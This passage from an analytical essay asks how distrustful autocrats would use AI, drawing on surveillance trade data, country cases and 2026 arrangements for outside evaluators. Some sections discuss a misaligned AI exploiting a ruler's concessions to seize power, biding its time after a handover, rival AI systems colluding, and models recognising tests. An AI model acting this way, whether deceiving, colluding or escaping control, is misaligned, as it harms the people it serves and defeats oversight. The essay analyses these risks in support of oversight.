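These results compare autocracies with democracies or mixed regimes, so they do not test the table's ranking of personalist rulers, parties and juntas.

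### Who bought AI surveillance

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021 to study trade in facial recognition. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition than their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots, would suggest, and they were especially likely to buy it from China.

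That comparison is relative. In absolute numbers, strong democracies imported more, averaging about 18 deals per country, compared with between eight and nine for autocracies and weak democracies. The figures also include sales to private companies and rely heavily on sellers' announcements, so secret purchases for a palace guard would not appear.

The timing of the purchases suggests that the buyers feared unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest, and they had not been buying more of it beforehand. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did imports of other advanced Chinese technology. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that unrest causes the imports.

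However, unrest usually means protests by citizens rather than plots by generals. A ruler who buys cameras to identify protesters is responding to a different threat from the one in the argument. The two threats can be linked, since a ruler facing large crowds has to wonder whether his soldiers will shoot, but they cannot be distinguished in the trade data.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, present evidence that mass protest has become the most frequent and destabilising threat to modern dictatorships. That partly qualifies Svolik's finding about insiders, which covers the years up to 2008. They found that regimes that relied more on digital repression also relied more on torture and imprisonment. Those regimes were using new technology alongside their jailers and interrogators, which counts against the idea that rulers buy it mainly to replace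 people. But the paper is from 2020, and neither internet censorship nor facial recognition could have done a jailer's job.

### Russia, Vietnam and Myanmar

Russia under Putin is a personalist regime by most accounts, and his response to the mutiny of June 2023 should reveal his preferences. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men towards Moscow, and much of the regular army did little to stop them. Putin then let the National Guard have tanks and other heavy weapons. The Guard's commander, Viktor Zolotov, used to run Putin's bodyguard. Much like the rulers Quinlivan studied, Putin reacted to a betrayal by arming a man he trusted.

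This is only moderate evidence against the table's prediction, because no machine available in 2023 could have defended Moscow. Russia also has more technical ability than the table predicts. It inherited strong scientific institutions from the Soviet Union, and Russian companies developed facial recognition that Moscow police use. A personalist ruler can evidently have good engineers if an earlier regime trained them.

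Vietnam is a clearer example of party rule, but control of its data is becoming less divided. The Ministry of Public Security runs the national data centre, which opened in August 2025, and in the same year it took over MobiFone, one of the country's largest mobile networks. To Lam, who has led the party since 2024, previously headed that ministry for eight years. The prediction in the table is that several organs will share control unless one leader captures it, and Vietnam may be such an exception. Because the prediction allows for both outcomes, it would be more useful if it specified when the other leaders would resist, as Beria's colleagues did.

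Myanmar's generals seized power in February 2021 and later held elections that excluded the party that had won the previous two, an arrangement that resembles indirect military rule. Seven weeks before the coup, the elected government had switched on facial recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei in parts of the capital. The generals therefore inherited the cameras and did not choose them out of distrust of their subordinates.

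Drones came to Myanmar's civil war largely because the army's enemies used them. Radio Free Asia's *Despots face a security rethink in the age of drones* (2025), an opinion piece, says the junta would arguably have won much sooner without drone warfare. It adds that Thailand's generals have probably noticed that their own citizens might not accept another coup meekly. Cheap drones can therefore make a ruler less secure. Myanmar's army has since expanded its own drone fleet, but the war and a shortage of soldiers, which led it to begin drafting civilians in 2024, are enough to explain that. There is no public sign that the generals have handed any of their own authority to software. This fits the table, but few governments of any kind have done so.

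The Gulf monarchies fit this argument worst. Their rulers rarely lose power, so fear should give them little reason to automate, yet Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have carried out deadly drone attacks in Yemen and Libya and are spending enormous sums on AI. Their wealth and foreign wars are enough to explain this. Prestige may matter too, since *Who's prone to drone?* found that states seeking higher status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

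### Rulers who depend on foreign suppliers

Most autocrats cannot build advanced AI themselves, so they have to buy it. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, an earlier version of the surveillance trade study, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import facial recognition from China if they lacked AI investment at home. The New Lines Institute's *As Drones Proliferate Authoritarian Regimes Profit* reports that China, Iran and Turkey met the demand for drones that the United States was reluctant to supply.

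Buying a surveillance system appeals to a ruler who fears his own people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly one spy for every 66 citizens. Frantz and colleagues use this figure to show how few dictatorships could afford such an organisation. At that ratio, a country of 10 million would need about 150,000 spies, and the ruler would have to worry about whether each of them was loyal. He can now buy a system instead and have the seller train a small group of officials to use it.

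Foreign technicians may also seem safer than local ones because, like the policemen Bahrain's monarchy recruits abroad, they have no relatives in the army and no candidate for the succession. But they learn a great deal. Beraja and colleagues cite a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation which reported that Huawei technicians had helped African governments spy on political opponents. In Uganda, according to the newspaper, security officers couldn't get into an opposition leader's encrypted messages until Huawei's staff helped them. Huawei denied this. If the account is right, a foreign company knew whom the president was watching and had a skill that his own officers lacked.

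A supplier can also withdraw its product. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using the company's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Israel is a democracy with a large technology industry, and it could move the data elsewhere. A poor autocracy that had replaced its informers with a rented system might have no replacement if it lost access.

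Suppose, in the simple model, that a machine built at home has a 1 percent chance of betraying the ruler through its own faults and a 3 percent chance of doing so because a local engineer has tampered with it. If L is 100 units and a person has a 5 percent chance of betraying him, he will accept at most 1 more unit of damage from the machine's errors than from a person's. An imported machine has the same faults, but he thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the supplier's government will turn on him, so he will accept 3 extra units. If he later quarrels with that government and the chance rises to 5 percent, he would be better off with people again unless the machine makes fewer mistakes than they do, but he may already have dismissed them.

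Relying on a foreign supplier for AI should make a ruler care more about foreign relations and less about palace politics. A ruling party with its own research institutes can search an imported system for backdoors, while a personalist ruler with few engineers has to trust the seller or hire another foreigner to check. Even if he ran a published Chinese model on his own computers, he would still need imported chips.

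Buying from rival countries would spread the risk, provided the sellers allow it. G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, used to rely partly on Chinese equipment. Under American pressure it agreed to remove that equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, so the ruling family has kept control of G42 within the UAE. But the company still needs American chips, and the US government decides how many it can have.

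## What a distrustful ruler gives up: autonomy, resources and outside scrutiny

A ruler who builds AI at home or buys it abroad has to decide what it may do without human approval, how much money, data and weaponry it will control, and which outsiders may examine it. If the argument is right, a distrustful ruler will be less careful about all three than someone cautious would be. There is almost no public evidence of rulers making these choices about AI, so the argument rests mostly on rulers' incentives and on how they have treated people.

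### Orders that nobody has to approve

General Xu Qinxian could refuse to lead troops into Beijing in 1989 because the order had to go through him. Anyone who has to approve a machine's decision can likewise refuse, stall or warn the target. A ruler who wants to prevent such disobedience therefore has a reason to let machines act without human approval.

Suppose an automated palace guard would give a disastrous order in 2 percent of crises, and an officer who has to confirm its orders would stop half of those, preventing a disaster in 1 percent of crises. Suppose also that blocking a sound order would be as bad as carrying out a disastrous one. A ruler who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the officer will side with plotters and block a sound order in a given crisis will remove him. A cautious ruler who puts that chance at 0.5 percent will keep him.

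The ruler could also require any two of three officers to approve each order. If each officer independently refuses a sound order 5 percent of the time, the chance that two or more refuse and block it is only about 0.7 percent. If each would refuse a disastrous order half the time, the three together would still stop half of such orders, just as one officer would. So even a fearful ruler might do better by adding approvers than by removing them. But this calculation assumes that the officers act independently, and he fears they won't. If all three belong to the same conspiracy, the chance that they block a sound order goes back up to 5 percent.

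A cautious ruler would probably sort decisions by whether he could undo them. He might let the AI freeze a bank account or lock a gate on its own, but not shoot anyone. He would make exceptions where people are too slow to react.

Xi Jinping's public position is closer to the cautious principal's. In November 2024 he and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American account, while Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US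 relations* (2026) that Xi said more broadly that AI should always remain under human control.

This is only weak evidence against the prediction that distrustful rulers will give machines more autonomy. The agreement that Bessent described requires a human, and Xi could meet that requirement himself even if he removed every general between him and the weapons.

### Moving money, data and weapons

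A ruler who distrusts an agency has good reason to take away whatever the agency could use against him, but he then has to put it somewhere else. Saddam Hussein gave his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, control of Iraq's weapons programmes and a large role in the security services. In 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan and told United Nations inspectors about the weapons.

An AI system that looks for plots would attract resources in a similar way. It needs computers to analyse phone records, bank transfers and personnel files, and it needs the records themselves, which ministries would rather not share. If it must also stop the plots it finds, it needs weapons. Whenever it reports that an agency is disloyal, the ruler has a reason to transfer some of that agency's work to the system.

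These transfers can add up without the ruler deciding to hand over most of the state. If the system starts with 10 percent of his security resources, and each year he gives it a fifth of what the other agencies still hold, it will control about 54 percent after three years and 70 percent after five.

A cautious ruler would give an AI system only the access and resources its task requires. He would not let any one system hold the files on suspects and also control weapons, because it could then both accuse a general and attack him. He would also keep some of the old staff in practice and regularly run the ministry for a day with the system switched off, to check that he could still do without it. But a fearful ruler turns to AI to get away from those staff.

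The documented transfers have gone to people. Putin gave tanks to the National Guard after the Wagner mutiny, and Vietnam's leaders put the national data centre under the Ministry of Public Security. The claim that a ruler would give the same things to an AI is an inference from such cases.

### Inspectors who look like spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. The Special Security Organisation, which protected Saddam, also helped hide the weapons, so anyone who worked out how it moved documents and equipment learned something about how to find him. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

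So a ruler who thinks that foreign inspectors are spies may be right. But keeping them out can also be dangerous. Saddam had destroyed his stockpiles by 2003, but he had obstructed inspectors for years, so few foreign governments believed him, and the United States invaded.

The same problem would arise with a palace AI system. An evaluator has to see whom it accuses to check whether the accusations are wrong. A journalist who reports on it tells those people that the ruler is watching them, and a judge who finds it unlawful could order the ruler to switch it off. A ruler who already fears rivals could see the evaluator, the journalist or the judge as another rival.

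A cautious ruler would still let some outsiders examine his AI, starting early in its development. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining only the finished model could not have prevented incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a developer uses internally before release. Others depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. Evaluators can't detect either kind of risk by questioning the finished model, which may also recognise that it is being tested.

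The evaluators also need influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on decisions. A ruler could let experts inspect the system, hide nothing from them, and then ignore their report.

### What a misaligned AI would gain

Suppose a misaligned system could seize power only if it could act before anyone stopped it, had enough weapons and money to succeed, and had escaped detection. Under a cautious principal, let each of these conditions be 20 percent likely. If they are independent, the chance of all three is

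0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent.

If the fearful ruler's concessions raise the chance of each condition from 20 to 50 percent, and the conditions are independent, the chance of all three rises from 0.8 to 12.5 percent, more than 15 times as high. The conditions are probably not independent, since a system with more data can also avoid detection more easily, and this makes the combined risk higher still.

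Such a system might not have to seize power, because the ruler might remove the officers who approve its orders if it reported them as likely traitors. A sycophantic system could have the same effect without any hidden aims.

The problem is worse for someone who uses AI to take power. Most of the people around him would oppose a coup, so he needs AI to do the work they would refuse to do. For the same reason, he can't easily ask them to monitor the AI, so he has to trust it. If it is misaligned, he has given it an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

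If the coup succeeds and the AI hands the ruler the country, he has some evidence that it is loyal, but how much depends on what a misaligned AI would have done. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that his system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would keep power for itself 80 percent of the time, and a loyal one never would, he should lower his estimate to about 5 percent after the handover. But a misaligned system might hand over power and wait, because a human leader is still useful for dealing with foreign governments. If it would do so 90 percent of the time, he should lower his estimate only to about 18 percent.

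An established autocrat is in a better position than a coup leader because he has had years to find engineers who would lose their positions if he lost his. His situation is closest to the coup leader's when he plans something his staff would resist, such as shelling one of his cities or replacing most of the officer corps, because he can't trust them to supervise the machines he would use.

### Tiberius and Sejanus

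In *Nexus*, Harari uses Lucius Aelius Sejanus, who commanded the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard, as a precedent for an AI that controls a dictator. Sejanus gathered the guard's scattered units into a single camp at Rome. When part of a cave collapsed on the emperor's dinner party in AD 26, Sejanus shielded Tiberius with his body, and Tiberius trusted him more than ever afterward. Tiberius then withdrew to the island of Capri. The historian Tacitus points out that soldiers carried the emperor's letters, so Sejanus could influence what Tiberius read as well as who got to see him.

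An AI system could end up in the same position without planning to. If it summarises the ruler's reports, screens his visitors and rates his ministers' loyalty, he knows his government only through the system. Harari told Spotmedia that to take over an authoritarian network, an AI would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". In the United States, by contrast, he said an AI that had learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaigning organisations. According to SuperSummary's account of *Nexus*, this is why he considers dictators the weakest spot in humanity's defences against AI.

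Tiberius did, however, defeat Sejanus, the commander of his guard. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent him a letter through a trusted slave, warning him that Sejanus was plotting. In AD 31 Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the same day. Tiberius survived because a warning reached him by another route and he had somebody ready to take over the guard. A ruler who lets one system handle all his messages and weapons has no other route for warnings and nobody ready to take over. Macro turned out to be a threat too, according to Tacitus, who writes that he had Tiberius smothered six years later.

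Harari's contrast with democracies also has limits. An American president commands the armed forces, and an AI that misled him about an attack could do enormous damage before Congress met. The institutions on Harari's list may rely on the same few AI models and so could share the same faults.

### A ruler who fears the AI most of all

A paranoid ruler may fear AI more than he fears any general. If so, he will refuse to give it weapons or let it act alone, and most of the argument does not apply to him. Harari hopes rulers will react this way, and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that this is possible.

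But fearing the AI will not make the ruler trust the people who could check it. He will still suspect that a foreign evaluator is a spy, and that an engineer who can find the system's faults might exploit them. If he mainly fears that somebody will turn the AI against him, he may let even fewer people near it. His fear is therefore more likely to stop him from giving AI too much autonomy than to make him allow enough scrutiny of it.

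The ruler may also fear the wrong systems. He could ban a machine gun that chooses its own targets because it is obviously dangerous, but let software summarise his morning reports because it looks harmless. The software could then control what he learns, as Sejanus did with Tiberius.

### AI systems that watch one another

A ruler could buy two AI systems from different makers and set each to watch the other, as he might with two security services. In one respect, this works better with software than with soldiers. An army strong enough to check a rival may also be strong enough to overthrow the ruler, which is the guardianship dilemma. Engineers, however, can build a system that can block another system's orders but not issue its own, a safeguard that a cautious principal would also use.

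But rival forces sometimes cooperate. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to his army. In 2019 its commander joined the generals in overthrowing him, and in 2023 the two forces went to war with each other. AI systems might cooperate as well, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 even though they ran on different models. Engineers can make that less likely by letting the two systems communicate only through records that people can read, but this requires people to read those records.

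Somebody also has to decide which system is right when they disagree. If each system wrongly reports on one day in a hundred that the other has turned against the ruler, he will get about seven false alarms a year. Each time, the other system will show nothing wrong. If he believes every report, he will keep switching off a system that works, but if he ignores them all, he has no safeguard. To judge which reports are true, he needs an expert who understands both systems, and he had hoped to avoid relying on such people.

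Rival AI systems can reduce the number of people a ruler has to trust, but he will probably still need some. Even OpenAI, which has far more expertise than any ruler's staff, uses outside evaluators. It recently had one of them, METR, stress-test the automated systems that monitor its models, and has provisionally agreed to another such test, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

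### Elected governments and companies cut oversight too

The comparison with democracies complicates the argument because Trump, an elected leader, was less cautious about AI than Xi, at least in public. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the U.S. and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

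AI companies also restrict outside scrutiny, partly because they fear leaks, as a distrustful ruler does. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

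OpenAI's behaviour supports the claim that fear of leaks reduces scrutiny, but it also counts against treating this as peculiar to autocrats. A competitive company may sometimes be as secretive as a frightened ruler, even though it faces no threat of a military coup.

Balesni and Korbak went on criticising OpenAI in public. In November California's attorney general sued the company, which he could do without the president's permission. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI had put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. An autocrat's engineers may object as strongly as Balesni did, but the autocrat can jail them, and no independent court will hear a case against him.

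Distrust is only one of several reasons to cut oversight, and elected leaders and companies have others. But when an autocrat acts on his distrust, fewer people can make him reverse the decision.

### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies then signed the White House's voluntary accord, which also calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

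Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR this access. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the secret material and publish their conclusions. An autocrat could use the same arrangement, but he would have to let the evaluators publish conclusions he disliked.

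OpenAI followed on 16 November, making an arrangement with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes others. The two arrangements differ mainly in how freely the evaluators can look around.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
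| Access | About the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records that bear on four agreed questions |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Substantive conversations only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is told |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
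| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

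The evaluators may also not be independent, because the companies choose them. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluation, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A ruler would have even more control over which evaluators he hired.

Outsiders have also tested Chinese models, and they need no permission when the weights are public. Most leading American models don't have public weights. But these tests cover the finished model, and Apollo argues that testing at that stage is too late. The tests also don't show whether Chinese companies let outsiders observe training. China has its own evaluators, such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but a state-backed evaluator like this one is hardly an outsider when it tests a system the state owns.

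The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI would not ensure outside scrutiny of a ruler's own AI systems even if every country copied them, because they give evaluators access to companies, not to armies or security services. A democracy's defence ministry might be as reluctant as an autocrat's government to give access to an outside evaluator such as METR.

The new US–China dialogue on AI does not fill this gap. The two governments announced it in September, and both official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for exchanges of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*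 (2026). Sharing these methods would be useful, but it would not let either side's experts test the other's models. The meeting produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents. If a Chinese military system acted without orders, someone would have to tell Xi before China could report it, and a frightened officer might call it a technical fault instead.
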